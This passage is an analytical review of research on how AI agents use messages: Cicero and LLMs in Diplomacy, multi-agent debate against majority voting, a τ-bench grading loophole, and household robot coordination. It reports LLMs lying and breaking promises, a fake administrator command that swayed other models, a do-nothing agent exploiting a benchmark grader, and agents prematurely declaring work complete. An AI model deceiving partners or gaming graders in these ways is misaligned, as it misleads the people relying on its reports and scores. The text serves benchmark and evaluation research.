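People also treated Cicero differently. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%). They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages but in only 7.1% of messages from people. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five by other people. By the end of a game, though, they could usually tell which players were programs, with an average F-score of 0.81. Cicero may therefore have persuaded fewer people partly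 because they distrusted a program, whatever it wrote.

### Giving Cicero messages from other games

Wongkamjan and colleagues also altered the messages, but only in games that Cicero played against itself. In each of 180 games, three randomly chosen powers could communicate and four were silent. The three used ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the experimenters performed a message swap, replacing each message with a random one from an earlier game, matched for sender, receiver and year.

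The choice of messages made no significant difference. The best condition, with only messages about game actions, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The researchers take this as support for their view that tactics drive Cicero's results.

That comparison doesn't separate planning from talk, because France's advantage comes from its position on the map. The estimate for messages is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9 centres. The average player holds just under five centres, so informative messages could still have added almost a fifth to a typical result.

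The result seems to conflict with the original team's simulations, in which a silent and deaf Cicero lost 3.8 points, but both could hold because the two experiments removed different things. Brown and colleagues cut one player off from six others who could all talk, while Wongkamjan and colleagues compared real messages with irrelevant ones among three players who could talk only to each other. Being left out of a large network of negotiations may hurt a player's score, while having better messages in a small one may help little.

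Neither team restricted Cicero's messages in games against people, although Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to. Their games against people show that a player can win at Diplomacy without being especially persuasive, so the score doesn't measure persuasion. But the games don't show that Cicero could have won without talking. A silent player might have found no allies and would have been easy to single out. Brown and colleagues report that in earlier games without dialogue, some people tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it.

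### Later language models

Newer experiments use general language models without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. With negotiation, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.65 points higher than Kimi-K2 on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, they don't report a test of whether the two leads differ, and with 20 games per model the change could be due to chance.

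*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another strong planner, o1, which held far fewer supply centres when the experimenters allowed negotiation. Evidently o1 wasn't ignoring the messages. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline.

Duffy and colleagues also compared promises with the next set of orders, using GPT-4o to identify the promises and judge whether the player had kept them. The four models they tested broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. These rates are much higher than Cicero's but not directly comparable, because they are shares of promises, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages. Some of the apparent betrayals may also have been mistakes. The models broke promises of support 66% to 76% of the time, and general models often write support orders that the game rejects as invalid. Since a failure to act counted as a broken promise,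 a model that tried to support its ally but wrote an invalid order could be counted as breaking its promise.

In a separate test, a model playing Turkey tried to improve its standing with six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. An attempt succeeded if the recipient stopped listing Turkey as an enemy. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time. The test didn't track whether recipients then gave different orders. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label messages for tactics such as apologising or sharing information about other players, but these labels describe only the sender's side.

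## Multi-agent debate compared with a simple vote

Agents in multi-agent debate do not have the conflicting interests that make messages in Diplomacy unreliable. Several language models, often copies of the same one, answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

A group of debating agents usually scores higher than one model answering once. But the group also produces several answers and picks the most common one, which can raise accuracy even if the agents exchange no messages.

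### What a vote adds without any messages

Suppose five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The vote is right 68.3% of the time, about 8 points more than a single agent. This gain depends on the agents making different mistakes. If all five always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 60% of the time.

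The accuracy of individual agents can also rise during a debate without any of them evaluating an argument. An agent that simply switches to the majority's answer improves from 60% to 68.3% accuracy. It has used its partners' answers, but the group is no more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers.

### Debate or Vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by counting the votes before the agents had read each other's answers. They used five copies of a small model and seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, plausible continuations of a text, and judgements of which reply is more helpful. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent reads every other agent's answer.

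| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

After two rounds, debate scored 2 to 7 points higher than a single agent. A simple vote scored higher still and took less computation, because it needed only the agents' first answers. The gain over a single agent is therefore not evidence that the discussion helped.

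With Qwen, debate's lower average came entirely from the two mathematics tests. In arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. On the other five tests, debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points. With Llama, voting scored higher on five of the seven tests. When Choi and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-4 on four tests, debate and voting were never more than about 1.5 points apart.

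Whether debate outscores a vote can depend on how answers are graded. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from the text using an earlier study's method, Qwen scored 75.3% on school mathematics with debate and 67.0% with a vote. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, it scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with a vote. Some of the benefit that earlier researchers attributed to debate may therefore have come from a grader that missed correct answers.

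### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The argument has four steps:

1. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight.
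2. The agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears.
3. Let A be the agent's total weight and p its chance of answering correctly, so the right answer has weight pA. If c of the n answers are right, the new chance is (pA + c) / (A + n).
4. If the agents it reads also have an average chance p of being right, the expected value of c is np. The expected new chance is then (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

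For example, an agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one has a 60% chance of being right. Reading five right answers raises that chance to 11/15, or 73%, and reading five wrong ones lowers it to 6/15, or 40%. Averaged over everything the agent might read, the chance stays at 60%.

The condition in step 4 holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when agents differ or read only some of their peers. Step 2 is the more questionable assumption because it gives a right answer with a clear proof the same weight as a wrong answer with a confused one. People expect debate to help because good arguments should persuade more than bad ones, and the model assumes they don't. The proof therefore shows that counting peers' answers does not improve an agent's expected accuracy, but it leaves open whether reading their arguments can.

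The result also concerns one agent's accuracy rather than the group's. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that debate may still change the correlation between the agents' answers. In the example with weights of 6 and 4, the majority of five such agents would be right in 68.3% of votes before an exchange but only 67.5% after one, because the agents have all moved in the same direction. If the starting weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the agents would be more easily swayed, and the figure after an exchange would fall to 64.6%.

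As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds. There are exceptions. Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. The series also seems to leave out the first exchange, since the researchers' notation calls the independent answers round 0. If the single-agent scores are the right starting point, Qwen fell from 81.4% to 54.0% in arithmetic after one exchange, which is far from flat. (Each reply had a limit of 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so some agents may have failed to finish an answer rather than changed their minds.)

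Discussion could raise accuracy if agents were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. To see how much this might help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any right answer an agent gave. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the plain vote. They also tried two methods that don't need an answer key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. In the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both methods beat ordinary debate on average, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, which is slightly below the plain vote.

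### Giving the vote the same budget

A vote over five answers takes little computation, which affects what comparing it with a debate can prove, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) explains in *PACE*. If a vote that uses less computation does at least as well as a debate, the exchange wasn't worth the extra computation. But if the debate does better, the extra computation may explain why. To show that the exchange itself helps, the debate has to beat a vote that uses at least as much computation.

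The cost of a debate grows quickly because the agents have to read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the same number of tokens would pay for

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. The first term counts the answers the agents write, and the second counts the messages they read. Here r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, a fair vote has 23 answers instead of five.

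Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with a vote using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. A three-round debate among five copies of the model scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so debate could still have a small benefit.

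*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a range of small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. Compared with a vote over nine answers, debate had no advantage in mathematics or general knowledge and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense. Both methods generated nine responses, but the vote used less computation because the debaters also had to read each other's messages.

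Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including debates. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but it lost its lead in 53 of these when compared with several independent answers. Six of the nine studies set out to test sceptically whether such systems help, so these figures don't show how often debate fails in general.

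### When debate beats a vote

If every agent receives the same prompt, their messages can't add evidence about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. They can only help an agent make better use of what it already has. Different models, however, may have different knowledge and make different mistakes, so each can benefit more from the others' messages.

The best evidence that this can work comes from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They paired different models to detect mistakes in text written by GPT-4. They asked the agents to quote evidence and add points the other had missed, rather than to win or agree. A judge then read the exchange. The score was F2, which is like F1 but gives more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms.

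Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and 83.5 when it debated with Llama 3.1 70B. In a separate comparison with equal token budgets, this kind of debate beat a vote over 14 answers from either model alone. It also beat a vote that combined 28 answers from both models, so using two models does not fully explain the gain.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because F2 penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms. If 60% of the texts contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every text would score 88. On the more balanced F1 score, the pair reached 76.3 in one run, compared with 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The partner also mattered, since GPT-4o-mini's F2 score with the much weaker Mistral-Small was 79.4, lower than its score alone. On school mathematics, where the models were already right about 90% of the time, debate did not help.

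Other gains from mixing models are less conclusive because the comparisons were unequal. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a mixed group averaged 82.5% and a vote over one model's answers averaged 78.1%, but the mixed group used 2,137 tokens per question and the vote used 1,376. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that mixed groups beat the average of their two models by up to 5.8%, but each model in that comparison reasoned alone. To show that the exchange helped, an experimenter would need to compare it with a vote over answers from the same mixture of models, using the same number of tokens.

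Debate should have a clearer advantage when agents start with different information. In one such task, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 18.2%, while a vote using nearly the same amount of compute scored only 1.0% because most agents' partial information pointed to the wrong answer. But debate still did worse than random guessing (25%), and replacing the messages with ones from other questions raised its score to 24.8%. Beating a vote therefore doesn't show that agents used the content of their partners' messages.

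### Useless and harmful exchanges

When debate doesn't beat a vote, the agents may have ignored each other, or they may have listened and been misled. A message swap helps distinguish the two cases, because replacing misleading messages should raise the score.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran this test with teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents read each other's reasoning in one condition, read reasoning about unrelated problems in another, and reviewed their answers without any messages in a third. All three conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions from subjects such as physics and logic.

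| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Unrelated messages | Second look alone | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
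| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

In Qwen's first row, agents that revised alone scored slightly higher than agents that debated, and so did agents that read about unrelated problems. The relevant messages therefore hurt Qwen's performance, even though the first two scores alone make debate look very successful. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated reasoning might have taught the agents some useful arithmetic, which would exaggerate the difference. They tested Qwen on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems but used only 100 questions for each of the other rows, and Llama's differences from revising alone were not statistically significant.

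The last two columns help to explain when an exchange does harm. Suppose agents correct a wrong answer with probability u and abandon a right one with probability v. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows, if these rates are constant, a round raises the agents' average accuracy only when it starts below

p* = u / (u + v).

For Ministral on GSM-Hard, this threshold is 0.107 / 0.807, or 13%. The model was already right 25% of the time, so we would expect debate to lower its accuracy, and it did. For Qwen on the same test, the threshold is 73%, and the exchanges corrected more answers than they spoiled. Qwen's debates still did worse than revising alone, which Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute to the final vote. A simpler explanation is that revising alone also corrects mistakes, and may do so more effectively because there are no misleading messages.

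Experiments that control the peers' answers show how strongly an agent can follow the majority. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o answered MMLU-Pro questions after seeing answers from four peers. Its accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. GPT-4o was using its peers' answers, but one correct peer was rarely enough to outweigh three wrong ones.

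In ordinary debates, following peers can harm nearly as often as it helps. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a study by Li and colleagues of models answering medical exam questions, counted 349 cases in which conformity replaced a wrong answer with a right one and 295 in which it did the opposite. A test that swaps in messages from other questions can miss this influence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro debates, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, which suggests that they influenced each other. Yet the debates scored only slightly higher with real messages (56.7%) than with swapped ones (55.0%).

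This false agreement also means that users can no longer tell from a split vote that a question is difficult. Mixed teams seem less prone to false agreement. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

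The instructions given to the agents may also matter. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small seek a consensus, the pair scored 76.9, about four points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Asking them to contribute missing evidence instead recovered more than half of that loss.

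## A customer-service benchmark that rewarded doing nothing

On τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a program that never read a message passed 38% of the airline tasks. Debating agents can do well without exchanging messages because they all receive the same question, but a customer-service agent seems to need the customer's messages, since it can't otherwise know what the customer wants.

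### How τ-bench grades a conversation

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024 and announced a third version in *τ³-Bench* (2026). A language model plays the customer and follows a description of the request. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. This creates information asymmetry, because only the customer knows the request and only the agent can look up the records and rules. The airline version has 50 tasks, such as cancelling a flight or changing a seat, and the retail version has 115 tasks about online orders.

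Most of the conversation has no effect on the score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from the second version, spells out the rule. Let D be the database at the end of the conversation, D* the database that results from replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy, and F the set of facts that the agent has to tell the customer. The score is

r = 1[D = D*] × Π_{f ∈ F} 1[f appears in the agent's replies],

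where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a task has no required facts, the second factor is 1 and only the database counts.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that grading by comparing databases gives an unambiguous result and removes subjective judgement. This method also prevents an agent from passing by politely confirming a booking it never made.

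### The non-refundable ticket

The trouble starts when a customer asks for something the policy forbids. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task in which the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent handles it as follows:

1. It reads the request and looks up the ticket.
2. It finds that the ticket is non-refundable.
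3. It refuses, and leaves the database as it was.

The correct actions change nothing, so D* is the same as the database at the start. The task has no required facts either, so any agent that leaves the database unchanged passes. The competent agent passes, but so does an agent that returns an empty reply. An agent that told the customer the refund was on its way and never issued it would also pass.

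Zhu and colleagues ran two agents on all the tasks. The first does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The second outputs all the data, and it passed 40% and 9.6%. It passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks because the grader searches for the required text anywhere in the replies. If the required text is "4", a reply that contains the whole database is bound to include it.

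An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, and Zhu's conference talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the same figure for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The do-nothing agent's lead of three percentage points is only one or two tasks out of 50, too few to conclude that it is better, but it is bad enough that an agent that does nothing scored about as well.

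Repeating the test makes the do-nothing agent look even better by comparison. Users of τ-bench often report passᵏ, the chance that an agent passes the same task k times in a row, because companies want reliable agents. A model that passes each task half the time has a pass¹ of 50% but a pass⁴ of 6%. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its airline score is 38% for any k.

### Did real models use the loophole?

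A trivial agent shows what the grader accepts, not how a language model earned its score. To see how much is left open, let e be the share of tasks that doing nothing would pass, a the model's success rate on those tasks, and b its success rate on the rest. Its overall score is

s = e a + (1 − e) b.

With s = 0.35 and e = 0.38, the GPT-4o agent's success rate on the other airline tasks, b, could be anything from 0% (if a = 0.92) to 56% (if a = 0). In retail, e is only 0.06, so b can vary by at most about 6 points. The flaw therefore makes airline scores very hard to interpret, but retail scores only slightly harder.

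The formula also shows that the GPT-4o agent can't have been systematically passive. A passive agent would have scored 38%, so the GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that an empty reply would have passed.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about another model, Qwen3-235B, on the airline tasks of the second version. The model passed 39% of 100 episodes. In 54 episodes it made wrongful calls to tools that change the database. Of these, 35 involved only extra changes, 9 involved the right tools with the wrong details, and 10 involved both faults. If none of the 54 passed, only 7 episodes failed for any other reason, such as doing too little. According to the airline's policy document, the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules, so the model could cancel flights it should have left alone. Qwen3-235B scored about as well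 as a program that does nothing had on the original tasks, but its main problem was doing too much.

Some passes may still have been undeserved. A model that refused a request after checking the fare would leave the database in the same state as one that got confused and gave up. To tell these apart, a researcher could make the ticket refundable without changing the customer's words. A model that checks the fare would then issue the refund, while a passive one would fail.

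The comparison with the do-nothing agent is also slightly unfair to real models, because the simulated customer makes mistakes. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 of them the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success, such as asking for the wrong thing. These errors cause an agent that listens to the customer to fail, but don't affect one that does nothing.

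The loophole would be more dangerous if developers trained a model on the same reward, because doing nothing would earn 38% of the airline reward from the start.

### Remedies and later releases

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build tests of agents. Several items apply here:

- The correct final state should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to produce it.
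- Required text should be hard to guess, and an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer.
- Researchers should report the scores of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

The first item is hard to satisfy for a refusal, since the correct final state is the initial one. Refusals should stay in the benchmark, because refusing a forbidden request is part of the job, but the grader could check more than the database. For the non-refundable ticket, it could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't give a refund. A simple text search would not be enough, because a search for "refundable" also matches "non-refundable". Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes a warning about negation for this reason. Reporting the do-nothing score is much easier and would at least have warned readers not to take 35% as evidence of skill.

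Later releases seem to have only partly adopted these remedies. The software for τ²-bench, the second version, can check whether the agent made particular tool calls and whether a statement about the conversation is true, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of a problem. But each task uses only some of these checks. *AppSci-Bench* keeps its airline score identical to the published one for τ²-bench, which is still the product of the database check and the check for required facts. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its judgment doesn't affect the score.

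Other people have corrected individual tasks. According to the *Benchmark* page of a Princeton leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, and the leaderboard offers a cleaned set of the other 26. The listed faults include answer keys that contradict the policy and bookings whose dates have already passed. A refusal task with a correct answer key has none of these faults, so it could stay in the cleaned set and still reward an agent for staying silent.

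Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Sierra says the fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the criteria. A tighter criterion could close the loophole for a given task, for example by adding a required fact, but Sierra's announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing agent or give its score on the revised tasks. Sierra still measures success on its new banking tasks by whether the agent made the correct updates to the database.

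Some newer tests are stricter. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces about 500 business tasks that specify which records must change, which must not, and what the agent must tell the user. In two of its five domains, the grader checks the database and also applies a written rubric. An empty reply would fail any task that required an explanation.

### A customer who has to act

In the original τ-bench, the customer can only talk. Barres and colleagues argue that in technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. Their τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the agent can change the customer's account but can't operate their phone. If roaming is off on the account and the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to turn roaming on and get the customer to turn airplane mode off.

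They model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Two players act on a shared world, each sees only part of it, and both receive the same reward. On each turn, one player either sends a message or uses a tool. The agent has 13 tools. The customer has 30, half for reading the phone's state and half for changing it.

The researchers built the tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a problem (turning airplane mode on), one that solves it (toggling airplane mode) and one that tests the result (checking that the phone has service). Combining the parts gave 2,285 tasks, from which they took a balanced sample of 114. They also used a program to check that no task counts as solved until every solution step is complete.

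With this check, an agent can no longer pass an ordinary repair task by doing nothing, because the phone is broken at the start and an unchanged phone fails. The check relies on the customer not repairing the phone unprompted. The customer is a language model that probably knows what airplane mode does, so Barres and colleagues designed it to use its tools only when the agent asks.

An agent could conceivably use a different shortcut and send every customer the same list of possible fixes, much as the data-dumping agent sent every possible answer. This wouldn't work for everything, because some of the fixes are toggles. A customer who toggles airplane mode when it is already off turns it on and loses the connection, so the agent needs to know the phone's current state.

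### What it costs to work through someone else

Barres and colleagues then asked how much of the difficulty comes from working with the customer. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, in three conditions. The no-user scores below are the normal scores plus the reported drops of 18 and 25 points.

| Condition | Who operates the phone | Extra information for the agent | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
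|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Customer | None | 34% | 42% |
| No user | Agent | A ticket with the problem and the success criteria | about 52% | about 67% |
| Oracle plan | Customer | Every tool call needed, for both sides | Above normal | Above normal, by a larger margin |

With 114 tasks and four runs of each, gaps of 18 and 25 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Barres and colleagues attribute them to having to communicate with a customer and share control. That is broadly reasonable, but the two conditions also differ in other ways.

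The agent without a customer gets a ticket that states when the problem counts as solved. In the normal condition, it has to learn about the problem from the customer, who may not describe it well, so part of the gap may come from the ticket's better description of the task. Errors by the simulated customer may also contribute. They prevented success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations, which would account for roughly 6 points. (The researchers' table lists these three errors, although its caption says there were none.) But an agent working alone has to choose among 43 tools instead of 13, which might make its task harder and the measured gap too small.

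The gap also shrank with task length, from about 30 to 40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones. In the normal condition, success was already close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, so it could hardly fall further. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that communication gets easier as tasks get longer. The agents also did worse on long tasks when they worked alone, so communication was not their only problem.

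The oracle plan partly separates the two directions of communication. An agent that is given every step needs little information from the customer and mainly has to give clear instructions. The plan helped both models, so working out what to do was part of the difficulty. Scores with the plan aren't a clean upper limit, though. With a more detailed policy document, both models did slightly better in the other two conditions but worse with the plan, perhaps because the extra guidance was confusing.

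None of these comparisons shows which messages an agent ignored. A failed repair could mean that the agent never asked about airplane mode, that it asked and disregarded the answer, or that the customer misunderstood a sensible instruction. Comparing solo and paired scores in mazes has the same limitation. To measure the causal influence of a single message, an experimenter could stop a conversation just after the customer reports that airplane mode is on, change the report to "off", and see whether the agent's next instruction changes.

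Agents have improved a great deal since these experiments. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before replying score about 85%, compared with about 54% for those that don't. These agents worked with a customer, so the scores don't show whether the gap between working with a customer and working alone has narrowed.

Sierra's voice tests provide a different kind of evidence that agents use what customers say. Voice agents from three companies passed between 31% and 51% of tasks with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% when the simulated caller had an accent, background noise and a poor connection, and sometimes interrupted. That drop would be unlikely if the agents were ignoring the customer's speech. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling. An agent that gives up at that point has changed nothing in the database,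 so it would still pass any refusal task that required no particular reply.

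## Household robots that did better in silence

In the telecom tasks, the agent and the customer each controlled something the other couldn't, so they had to talk to complete a repair. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, studied two simulated household robots that also had different skills and different views of a house. With all three language models tested, the robots finished fewer chores when they could message each other.

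### Chores with and without a channel

The chores come from an earlier benchmark, *PARTNR*, for which Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 instructions, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, across 60 simulated houses. A program checks what happens in the simulator against a list of conditions. An episode succeeds only if the pair meets every condition, and the share of conditions met is a separate score.

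One agent is a four-legged robot and the other is a humanoid. Both can carry things, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch something on. Each plans with its own language model and keeps its own map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has come across. Neither can read the other's map. Movements such as picking up a cup always work, so failures come from planning and coordination.

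Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added a message channel in two versions, one in which sending a message takes up the agent's turn and one in which the agent can send a message alongside an ordinary action. They also tried prompts that invited more messages. The baseline was pairs of agents without a channel. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conflict rate measures how often both agents chose the same action on the same target at the same time.

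| Channel | Success | Conditions met | Conflict rate | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costs a turn | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.76 |
| Costs a turn, more messages invited | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.18 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.35 |
| Free, more messages invited | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.15 |

Without a communication channel, the two copies of Sonnet nearly always tried to do the same thing. Letting them exchange messages almost eliminated this duplication, but their success rate fell by 18 points. An evaluator who measured only how well they divided the work would have considered the channel a great improvement.

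The other two models showed the same pattern when sending a message used up a turn. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, success fell by 37 points and conflict by 60. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, success fell by 5 points and conflict by 41.

The price of a message can't explain the drop, because free messages lowered Sonnet's success even further. Success also fell steadily as the number of messages rose, but this doesn't prove that the extra messages did harm, because agents may write more when a chore is going badly.

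The two scores for Sonnet reveal something about how the episodes failed. Every successful episode has all its conditions met, so the failed silent episodes must have averaged

(0.755 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) = 17%

of their conditions. With messages that cost a turn, the same calculation gives 40%. Talking pairs that failed had therefore got further with the chore, on average, than silent pairs that failed. This fits a pattern the researchers describe in the transcripts, in which one agent reports that a stage is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop with work left to do. In silent versions of the same episodes, the agents kept going and finished. With free messages the figure is only 18%, so those pairs must often have gone wrong earlier.

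### Measuring what the two agents know

To find out what the messages did to the agents' knowledge, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared the two maps. Let V₀ and V₁ be the sets of things each agent has seen by a given moment. Observation convergence is their overlap, the number of things both have seen divided by the number that at least one has seen:

OC = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|.

Belief convergence also counts what an agent has heard about. If Bᵢ contains everything agent i has seen plus everything its partner has mentioned to it, then

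BC = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|.

The difference BC − OC is what the messages add to exploring. For a silent pair it is zero by definition.

The other two measures concern the content of messages. Write μ(m) for the things that message m names, V_s for what the sender has seen and V_r for what the receiver has seen. Information novelty is the share of named things that the sender has seen and the receiver has not:

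IN(m) = |μ(m) ∩ (V_s \ V_r)| / |μ(m)|.

Belief-sensitive messaging (BSM) is positive when messages favour things the receiver lacks and negative when they favour things both agents have already seen. A simple version subtracts one share from the other:

BSM(m) = ( |μ(m) ∩ (V_s \ V_r)| − |μ(m) ∩ V_s ∩ V_r| ) / |μ(m)|.

One message from a successful episode shows how the measures work. The pair had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot reported that it had placed the pineapple on a kitchen counter and told the humanoid how to put the food beside it. The message named the pineapple, the food, the counter and the kitchen. By the researchers' count, only the sender had seen two of these four, and neither agent had seen the other two. Information novelty is 2/4, or 0.5. The simple version of BSM is (2 − 0)/4, also 0.5, so the message was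 well targeted to its recipient.

Suppose each agent had seen ten things before the message, six of them the same. Observation convergence is then 6/14, or 0.43. The message adds four things to the receiver's beliefs. The sender has seen two of them, which raises the overlap from six to eight. Neither agent has seen the other two, which raises the union from 14 to 16. Belief convergence is then 8/16, or 0.50. Without the two unseen things, it would have been 8/14, or 0.57.

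Messages like this were unusual. When sending a message used up a turn, Sonnet's overall BSM was slightly negative (−0.085), mainly because its messages about plans tended to mention things both agents already knew. Progress reports were about neutral (+0.001). When messages did not use up a turn, the overall figure fell to −0.232, as agents repeated nearly identical reports whether or not the partner needed them.

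### Objects that neither agent had seen

Depending on the condition, 60% to 69% of the things the agents mentioned were on neither agent's map. When sending a message used up a turn, Sonnet made 511 mentions. Of these, 337 were of things on neither map, 110 were of things both agents had already seen, and only 59 were of things the sender had seen and the receiver had not.

These mentions had a large effect on the alignment scores:

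| Channel | OC at the end | BC at the end | Added by messages | Added when unseen things are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs a turn | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Free | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

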